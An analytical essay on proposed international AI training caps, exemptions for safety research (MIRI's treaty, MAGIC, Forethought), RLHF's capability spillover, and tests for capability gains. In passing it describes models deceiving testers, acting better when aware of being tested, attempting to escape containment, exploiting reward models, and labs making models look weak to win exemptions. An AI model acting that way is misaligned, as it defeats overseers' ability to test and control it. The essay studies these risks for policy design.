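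Scher and colleagues rely on the research ban to keep the ceiling effective. Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would reduce the effort going into it to somewhere between 1% and 10% of the previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a sixfold yearly gain would become a gain of at most about 1.2-fold, and the ceiling would take at least ten years to loosen by a factor of six. So the ceiling would last only if the research ban worked. The ban also wouldn't slow progress before the treaty takes effect. MIRI imagined a delay of one to two years when it chose the numbers in November 2025, and one of those years has already passed.

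If the ban fails and all the thresholds fall 36-fold, the lower thresholds will restrict safety research too. The interpretability model that needed no report would need approval, and the fine-tuning run that needed approval would be illegal. Better algorithms would normally make up for this by letting researchers study equally capable models with less computation, but the paper's approved list keeps new methods out of monitored runs. Laboratories that obeyed the treaty would have to work under the lower thresholds with old algorithms, even though the thresholds fell because violators had new ones.

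The draft treaty also makes the ceiling hard to lower. Both countries must agree to any change, a rule that Scher and colleagues regard as protection against political pressure to weaken the treaty. But a fixed ceiling becomes weaker as algorithms improve. The Director-General can lower it for 30 days in an emergency, but either country can then restore the old ceiling by refusing to agree to the change. A ceiling that fell automatically each year unless both countries voted to keep it would suit the treaty's purpose much better.

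### Objections

Two objections to the treaty are that governments will never agree to it and that it could not work. Scher and colleagues accept the first for now. They write that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. The technical doubts are harder to answer. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher replies that ideas which succeed in small experiments often fail at scale, so a secret project would eventually need a larger and more visible cluster. He also relies heavily on whistleblowers and on the small number of people, perhaps tens of thousands, who can do frontier research. Because nobody can interview every copy of a model, that number will matter less as AI systems take over more of the work.

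*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI company Cohere, raises a different problem. It argues that computation is a poor measure both of what a model can do and of how risky it is. MIRI largely agrees but knows of no better measure that works before training. This reply is adequate for a ban on new models, but it doesn't help with exemptions, because someone still has to judge the research itself. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher acknowledged how hard it is to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work.

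One objection is that the treaty would criminalise science. The paper calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but necessary here, because the ceiling would otherwise become less effective until ordinary home computers were dangerous. It cites American law on nuclear secrets, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. It is still unsettled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing the supposed secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

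The paper is gentler than the website draft, which would let the agency monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. The paper does not include monitoring of whereabouts, and it explicitly encourages research on specific applications such as medicine. Its vague boundary between permitted and banned research would still deter careful people more than reckless ones. A safety researcher who might face prison over the interpretation of "materially" will choose a less interesting project. Advance rulings would help, provided that they still protected the researcher if the Director-General later changed the boundary.

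*The draft treaty would give too much power to too few people.* Under it, a laboratory in Paris that wanted to fine-tune a model for an alignment experiment might need the signatures of an American and a Chinese official, with no French vote on the council. Either official could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a tariff dispute. If France complained, the same council would settle the dispute.

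Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Anyone who shares that forecast will see the treaty as less dangerous. They defend the two vetoes by arguing that no agreement can work without both countries. They are probably right, since neither government seems likely to accept the website draft's council, where it could be outvoted on its own security.

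None of this explains why the inspectors need unlimited time or why they may refuse without giving reasons. The paper could keep both vetoes and still require each inspector to answer within 30 days and explain any refusal in writing. The laboratory in Paris could then change its plan and apply again, and a pattern of refusals unrelated to safety would at least be visible.

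## One authorised international laboratory: the MAGIC proposal

MIRI's draft treaty would make every large safety project apply for its own exemption, which in one version needs a vote of the Executive Council. An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP worldwide but exempt one international laboratory in advance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can.) Narrow systems for jobs such as medical imaging would stay legal everywhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a small precedent, since it lets each country run a single small-scale facility.

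A ban that exempts an institution is much easier to police than one that exempts a purpose, because an inspector only has to decide whether a training run took place inside the laboratory, not whether it counts as safety research. Somebody still has to judge what the laboratory may train.

### Who could join, and what they would get

The United States and China could start the consortium with a first group of countries, and every other country could join later. Members would order cloud companies to block training runs above the limit and would check on one another. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would face export controls on advanced chips. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban, but joining would not give a country access to the research. The laboratory would admit only a few people, selected for expertise, security and a balance of nationalities.

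The laboratory would keep its sensitive systems behind an air gap, physically separated from every outside network. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaking. They also could not work on similar projects after leaving, which would put off many good researchers. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large secrets can be kept. But Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the bomb. An AI laboratory would also have to keep its secrets from governments, including some whose scientists worked there.

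The laboratory would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are "provably safe". It would make these more capable only after it had succeeded, and then slowly. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Members would share these, and later the profits from general-purpose AI, although the proposal does not specify a formula for dividing them.

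Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that safety research could also advance capabilities. Their laboratory might find out how to get the same performance from a smaller opaque model, which would make the system easier to understand, but applying the same method to the largest models would make them far more capable. They would therefore require every finding to be vetted before it is shared, even with researchers from member countries. This is the opposite of the AI Futures Project's publication rule, and it would leave safety researchers outside the laboratory without many of the results they most need. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress than one, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although it would be somewhat less secure.

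The starting point is also out of date. If training has become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today would match one trained with about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, or ten times the compute used to train GPT-4. A laboratory founded today would have to choose between going back to GPT-4's level, which is safer, and starting from current models, which is more informative.

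### Miotti's treaty leaves the laboratory out

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the proposal, wrote two related papers the same year that differ on the exemption. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) would allow only MAGIC to train above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies working above a lower "danger threshold" would have to convince a regulator that their systems are safe.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a full draft treaty, has no such exception. It sets the danger threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips reach in about 17 hours. Each country must prohibit civilian and military development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Article VI calls for members to negotiate an international agency to research how to control very powerful AI, but does not authorise the agency to train or keep any. The agency is not a state, so the ban might not bind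 it directly, but its host country would have to enforce the ban on its own soil. Read literally, the treaty would prevent the agency from keeping even a copy of GPT-4.

The agency could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI safely. It would have to find that evidence using models below the cap, the same catch-22 that the California Chamber of Commerce saw in SB 1047. The cap would also be lifted for everyone at once, whereas an exempt laboratory would let one cautious group try first while everyone else waited.

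### A dilemma for the exempt laboratory

There is a serious argument that the treaty is better without the laboratory. People support a cap because nobody knows how to build much more powerful AI safely. If exceeding the cap is safe, countries will want to do it themselves, for their own armies and hospitals. If it is unsafe, an AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous when international officials built it. Either way, it is hard to justify an exemption for one laboratory. It is also much easier to tell a government that nobody may exceed the cap than that only a more responsible group may.

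A training run might be safe in an air-gapped laboratory that tests for a year before the next run, but unsafe at a company with competitors and customers. The first half of the dilemma overlooks this because it treats safety as a property of the model alone. The political point still holds, because a country that watches the laboratory run a model without trouble for two years will want to build a copy of the laboratory. A share of the medicines and profits would weaken that desire, but it would not give the country control of the technology. Unequal bans can last, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has let five countries keep nuclear weapons since 1970 while forbidding them to its other members, and only North Korea has left.

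Defenders of the laboratory answer the second half by arguing that it would mean fewer actors, better security and no commercial race. Suppose five companies each train one very large model, and each has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe through its own haste or poor security. There is also a 2% chance that the alignment methods they all use are flawed, which would cause a catastrophe whoever did the training. The total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97⁵, or about 16%. A single laboratory that eliminated haste and poor security would reduce the risk to 2%.

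That is a strong case for the laboratory over a race. But the alternative in the dilemma is a ban without exceptions. While such a ban holds, nobody carries out these runs, so they pose no risk. The laboratory is better than a complete ban only if it produces knowledge that is worth the 2% risk.

The laboratory might reduce the total risk of catastrophe, because every ban ends eventually, by decision or by collapse, and the laboratory's findings could make later AI development safer. Suppose the laboratory has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI development after the ban has a 30% chance. The total risk stays the same if the laboratory's findings reduce the later risk to about 28.6%, because 0.98 × (1 − 0.286) is 0.70, the same chance of survival as without it. If its findings reduce the later risk to 20%, the total falls to about 22%, and the laboratory is clearly worthwhile. If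 researchers could learn the same things from models below the cap, the laboratory only adds danger. The case for exempting it therefore depends on whether the important problems appear only in larger models.

Slower steps are the strongest reply in the laboratory's favour, because they can reduce the shared ignorance that the other replies do not address. They work only if danger grows gradually enough for tests to catch it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that new abilities can surprise a model's own developers and that future progress may come in jumps. A model that deceives its testers would also make slow steps look safer than they are.

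The laboratory can work slowly only if no secret project is catching up. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. If that is right, the laboratory could proceed cautiously for several years. But if hidden projects find better algorithms, the laboratory would have less time, and its members would start pressing it to hurry.

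### Joint projects since 2025

Newer proposals for joint projects are mostly more ambitious about capabilities. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, takes Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, as its model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies, fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead of its rivals that it can stop for months at dangerous moments. Forethought also expects far more safety work to get done once AI systems can do the research, so it would rather slow down then than earlier.

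This is a much weaker exemption for safety research than MAGIC, because it would give the largest training runs in the world to a body whose purpose is to build AGI, which a ban is meant to delay. But it would leave much more room for training outside the project. In the version with a full draft treaty, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, member countries need permission only above 10²⁷ FLOP, though they must also accept oversight to show that they are not training a model to automate AI research. Training a GPT-4-sized model on data with dangerous text removed takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so any team with the money could try it, whereas under MAGIC only the laboratory could.

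Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes narrowing the monopoly further, to large training runs that also aim to automate AI research or develop other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. It argues that a blanket ban would also stop AI that helps people forecast, negotiate and respond to the risks. The narrower monopoly brings back the problem of judging what a run is for, and Forethought admits that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one.

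*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, including a partnership between companies and American allies that would attract members by offering access to advanced chips. Control over chips could even create an exempt laboratory without a ban. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct supplies for national defence, to take the chips that frontier training needs. Nobody outside the government's project could then train a frontier model. Whether the Act permits this is contested.

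Forethought itself lists the main objections to a joint project: bureaucracy could make it slow or incompetent, involving more countries gives spies more chances, and a monopoly concentrates power and reduces innovation. The author has grown more hesitant since writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own long-term proposal, existing companies would keep training AI in monitored data centres instead of leaving it to a single laboratory. They would work under a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China raise together. Nobody would be exempt, so no country would have to accept that a more responsible group is allowed to do work forbidden to it. One of the plan's authors argues that having frontier AI in more companies and countries also makes it harder to abuse. The drawback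 is that any of several companies could make a fatal mistake.

It is unclear who would decide when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives the two governments no way to settle disputes except bargaining and threats. A commenter on that essay adds that governments strong enough to carry out the plan could quietly drop the parts that limit their own power. The same objection applies to MAGIC, because its founders could keep the laboratory and stop sharing the benefits, and a country that had given up its own frontier research would have little to bargain with.

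### Before each larger model

Hausenloy and colleagues require proof of safety before the laboratory builds anything more capable, but they do not say who would check it. In *Taking control*, Miotti asks for "compelling affirmative evidence" that satisfies the laboratory's researchers and world leaders. A company with a smaller model would have to convince an outside regulator, so the laboratory with the most dangerous models would face less independent review. MAGIC would also set the cap, certify the regulators who apply the lower threshold, and run the system for emergency shutdowns. A separate body should hold those powers.

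Forethought would leave the decision to member governments, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Deploying a model would require a two-thirds majority, but the draft treaty does not list starting a larger training run as a major decision. The project would follow a scaling policy approved by a two-thirds majority, and within that policy the United States could apparently authorise the next run alone. If the danger begins during training, the vote on deployment would come too late to prevent it.

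Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the best oversight procedures, though she designed them for an American project and takes no position on whether there should be one. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse the training of new models. At each checkpoint, the project would have to present a case that continuing is safe, and a risk team independent of the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Staff who disagreed would have a protected process for resolving their objections. Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and whenever effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a fixed factor. In the companies' own safety frameworks, she found factors of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If the laboratory went from 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP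 with no change in algorithms, those factors would trigger six, three and two reports respectively.

The evidence is the hardest part. Miotti suggests that a developer might have to explain how its system reaches conclusions, show that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and show that defeating its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He adds that experts do not yet know how to demonstrate safety in this way. The cost of defeating safeguards matters less in a sealed laboratory with no customers. It would be more useful to show that the last model behaved as the staff had predicted in writing before they trained it, and that the containment held against a model's attempts to escape. The laboratory should also have to show that it cannot answer its next research question with a smaller model. Without that requirement, it could justify each new model by the success of the previous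 one, and would end up building the same models as the companies it replaced.

A limit on risk has to cover the whole series of models. If the board allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of six doublings, the total would be nearly 6%. To keep the total at 1%, the board could allow only about 0.17% at each doubling. Nobody can currently estimate such a risk that precisely, so a board that took the limit seriously would refuse most requests, though the laboratory could still study the models it had.

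Refusing the next model would not stop a dangerous one that already exists, so Forethought proposes encrypting each model and dividing the key among the nine founding members. Unlocking a model would require six of them, so any four could prevent it by withholding their parts. This would protect only stored copies, because the laboratory has to unlock a model to use it. For running models, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres.

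## Learning from human feedback: safety research that raised capabilities

The MAGIC laboratory would vet every finding before sharing it, because a safety result can also help people build stronger AI. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's judgements of a model's behaviour into the scores that train it. Researchers who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong aims developed it from 2017 onwards. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT. People in AI safety still disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm.

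### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that scores each attempt, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. A robot that earns points for cleaning a table may find a way to collect the points and leave the table dirty. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. Paying a person to score every attempt would have cost far too much, since training can take thousands of hours of experience. They therefore trained a second network to predict what a person would prefer:

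1. The AI system attempts the task, and the researchers take clips of one or two seconds from its attempts.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system so that it earns higher scores from the reward model.

These steps run at the same time. People keep judging new behaviour, which makes it harder for the system to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

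If the reward model gives two clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, its predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e^*R*₁ ÷ (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

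Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. The experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the judges gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Even this first paper contained a small capability gain. On some tasks the system learned better from human judgements than from the true scoring formula, possibly because people gave it credit for partial progress.

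Researchers next tried the method on language models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls a 2017 prototype, built on an older kind of language model, that did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI finished a working version in 2019, after building a lot of infrastructure for training language models. A follow-up seemed ready for use in products.

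The product version was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that continued text fluently but often failed to do what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for it to imitate, then ranked its answers to train a reward model. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

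InstructGPT also gave truthful answers more often and produced less abusive text, so it was alignment work. But it scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers had to mix pre-training text back into the training to recover most of the loss. A regulator who looked for capability spillover on those tests would have concluded there was none. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained by a similar method, came out that November.

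### The dispute over the net effect

Christiano defends RLHF partly by pointing to the research it made possible. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in how such training might fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges, need the same techniques. He thinks researchers learn more by building a basic solution and studying how it fails than by arguing about its failures in advance.

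He also thinks the downside was small. In his view, imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so any acceleration they cause should usually be small. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language models, accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If safety researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

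Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought something like $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He doubted that somebody else would soon have done the same, because the only other laboratory with its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chatbot that anyone could use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good the models were. He argued that supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect.

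A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. An outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that the alternative to RLHF did not produce a viable product. The episode supports him if the guess was right. It also shows that averages can mislead, because two training methods may score about the same on ordinary questions but differ enormously when thousands of people are trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

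When the two men eventually compared estimates, Habryka put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building advanced AI. He also worried about having more companies in the race. Christiano attributed little of the effect to RLHF, while Habryka attributed at least half of it.

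The argument that someone else would have made the same discovery is reasonable when anyone may do the research, but it fails under a training ban. If the law forbids everyone else from doing the work, an exempt laboratory's discovery is much less likely to have happened without the exemption, and most of the resulting acceleration is due to the exemption. A regulator should therefore give spillover more weight than Christiano does.

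Christiano finds another objection more compelling than Habryka's, which is that researchers could have worked first on problems that small models can help to solve and taken up RLHF later. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size and began to work only on stronger ones. They needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. This is a good reason for an exemption to prioritize work that can succeed within its computation ceiling.

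### Interpretability and better architectures

Interpretability findings have helped people design better models too, though the gains are smaller and harder to attribute. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu and colleagues at Stanford used small tests of this copying ability to learn why designs that needed less computation were worse at language than the transformer, then built a layer that fixed the weakness. Poli and colleagues (2023) used similar tests in *Hyena Hierarchy* and matched a transformer's performance with 20% less training computation. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a 20% saving equals about six weeks of progress.

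In another example, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) looked at where models direct their attention and found that a surprising amount goes to the first few words of a text, whatever those words mean. Keeping those words in memory, along with the most recent ones, let existing models process millions of words without breaking down, and was up to 22 times faster than an older method that recomputed everything.

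The papers on these designs came from researchers who wanted efficient models rather than from safety research, but they show what other people can do with a description of how a model works. Nobody knows how much of Hyena's 20% to credit to interpretability, since its designers also had many other ideas. But finding the induction heads could help someone else build a faster model even if the people who found them never built one, and an audit of their own models would have found no gain.

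### When safety scores follow capability

Exempting any project that improves scores on safety tests could also exempt ordinary capabilities research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues summarised the general knowledge and reasoning of each of dozens of models in one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely and also rose with training computation, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as the result of safety research.

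Ren and colleagues would define safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability. An exemption using this definition would count only safety gains beyond what a model's general capability predicts. This is a useful check on a company's claims, but it can't establish whether a particular method also raises capabilities, because a correlation across dozens of finished models doesn't isolate one method's effect on one model.

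Anthropic's 2026 figures show the same pattern in a more sophisticated test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post about pacing, gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 from the smallest model to the largest, so misalignment fell by about 16% as the underlying model became stronger. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

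His own explanation is that a more capable base model learns more from the same alignment training. If so, the improvement in safety is real even though it depends on capability, and a rule that excluded everything correlated with capability would exclude it. Such a rule would rightly not count training a bigger model as safety research, but it might also exclude a method that makes models better at understanding what people want.

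### Proving that a gain is small

A researcher who wants an exemption might train a model with and without a new method, find no significant difference on a benchmark, and report that the method does not raise capabilities. That conclusion is unsupported if the experiment was too small to detect a gain. Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than an existing one. They choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, called the margin, and try to show that the true difference is smaller.

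As a hypothetical example, a laboratory has a new way to train models for honesty. Its ordinary models score about 60% on a benchmark of coding tasks. When it retrains the same model from different random starting points, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The regulator will accept a gain of less than 1 point.

The laboratory trains three models with the method and three without, and the average with the method is 0.4 points higher. For *n* runs of each kind and noise of *σ*, the standard error of the difference is

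*σ* × √(2 ÷ *n*) = 1.5 × √(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.2 points.

The observed gain of 0.4 points is well within the noise. The laboratory calculates a 95% upper confidence limit by adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed gain, which gives 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 points. The result is compatible with no gain and also with a gain more than twice the margin. A test with three runs of each kind would miss a real gain of 2 points about half the time.

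To pass, the upper limit has to be below the margin *δ*. If the method truly adds nothing, the number of runs of each kind that gives an 80% chance of passing is

*n* = 2*σ*² × (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ *δ*².

| Margin | Runs with the method | Runs without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 point | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| half a point | 112 | 112 | 224 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. A method with a true gain of half a point also needs 112 runs of each kind to pass at a margin of 1 point, because its gain is only half a point below the margin.

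The choice of test determines who has the burden of proof. If a project may go ahead unless somebody finds a significant gain, noise helps the researcher, and a laboratory can improve its chances by running fewer experiments. If the researcher must instead show that the upper limit on the gain is below a margin, noise makes approval harder, so the laboratory has a reason to do the experiment properly.

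Repeating the experiment enough times may be impossible under the ban. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model like those in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so 56 runs would take 1.1 × 10²⁴, more than MIRI's draft treaty allows for any single run. A laboratory can reduce the number of runs by training models in pairs that share the same starting parameters and order of data. If that gives the paired results a correlation of 0.75, seven pairs provide the same precision as 28 pairs trained independently. Repeating fine-tuning experiments also takes much less compute than repeating pre-training.

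A regulator would want to check more than coding. If a harmless method has to pass ten benchmarks and has an 80% chance on each, it passes all ten only 11% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Raising that to 80% takes 61 runs of each kind instead of 28. Leaving out benchmarks makes approval cheaper, but it also increases the risk of a mistake like the one a regulator could make with InstructGPT.

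### Gains the experiment misses

Some methods help only large models. Christiano's first language prototype looked unpromising in 2017, and five years later the same basic approach was part of the most successful AI product in the world. An honest laboratory would have shown the regulator the prototype and received an exemption. Testing at several sizes makes such methods only a little easier to detect. In a hypothetical example, a method adds 0.1 points at 10²⁰ FLOP, 0.3 at 10²¹ and 0.9 at 10²². All three gains are below the 1-point margin, but if the trend continues, the gain will be 2.7 points at 10²³ and over 8 at 10²⁴. With noise of 1.5 points, it would take thousands of runs to distinguish the first two gains from zero and see the trend.

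Other methods are useful mainly in combination. A tool that finds mistakes in training data may add little when a model learns by imitation but a great deal when it learns by reinforcement, because the model would otherwise learn to exploit those mistakes. Ten approved methods make 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations in all, so no laboratory could test every one.

The largest omission is what the researchers have learned. An interpretability team might discover that a fifth of all training steps are wasted and record this in its notes without training a new model. Tests of the team's models would then show no gain. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) count such unused progress as part of the "software overhang" that builds up under a cap, and warn that somebody could leak or steal it. They would therefore like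 to limit algorithmic research as well as training. Auditors of exempt research need to read the notes as well as test the models, unless the rules rely on publication, as the AI Futures Project proposed.

### Capability indices

A single measure of general capability would avoid the problem of ten separate tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one such measure, which uses a method from educational testing. It rates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between the two. A hard new benchmark can therefore replace one that every model now passes. Epoch AI has also combined these scores with data on training computation to estimate how much of the industry's progress came from more computation and how much from better software. Such estimates are useful for setting a ceiling, but they cannot attribute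 the progress to particular projects.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models and set shared safety standards using pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity differently, and lower is better for both. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects the next group of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, laboratories would agree on a minimum loss and stay above it until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

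Loss has two advantages for judging exempt research. A laboratory can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it usually varies much less between runs than a benchmark score, so the laboratory would need fewer runs to show that a gain is below a margin. Loss suits research on pre-training, such as data filtering, but it is useless for judging RLHF because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

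Kaplan makes this his first objection to limits based on loss. The figures for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 reports them, are striking:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 were OpenAI's first reasoning models, with far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. The reinforcement learning behind these gains mostly uses automatic graders, which check an answer or run a program, instead of a reward model trained on human preferences. How much it owes to RLHF is debatable, but researchers at OpenAI already had years of practice in training language models by reinforcement when they built it.

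A developer can also make its loss look worse without making the model less useful, for example by changing how training ends or adding another objective. In an extreme case described by Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan thinks an index of finished models is harder to game, because customers care about performance rather than loss. A company that wanted a low index score would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

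This argument is much weaker for exempt research. A laboratory with no customers, as MAGIC's would be at first, loses nothing by making its models look weak, and it has a strong incentive to do so if its permission depends on showing no gain in capabilities. Outside testers would have to run the experiments themselves and be free to fine-tune the models to bring out any hidden abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and evaluators with that access could do this testing.

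Kaplan's remaining objection is that capping pre-training alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants monitoring and the share of development done by AI to get at least as much attention as model performance.

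Loss figures also can't be compared between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test set. It would be harder to correct for changes in how much progress a given drop in loss represents. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A margin of 0.01 therefore equaled five and a half months of progress under the old trend and equals about three weeks under the new one. The capability index did not accelerate nearly as much, so no fixed conversion between the two measures would have stayed accurate.

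Indices also miss some abilities, because they depend on tasks that someone can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may be slower on tasks whose results are harder to verify. The abilities that matter most to a training ban may be the worst measured. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that abilities useful in AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

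### No gain, a small gain, or a gain worth having

No experiment can prove that research produces no capability gain, because ruling out even the smallest gain would take an infinite number of runs. If a rule required this proof, officials would either refuse every application or quietly accept "no significant gain", which would reward small and noisy experiments because they are less likely to detect a gain.

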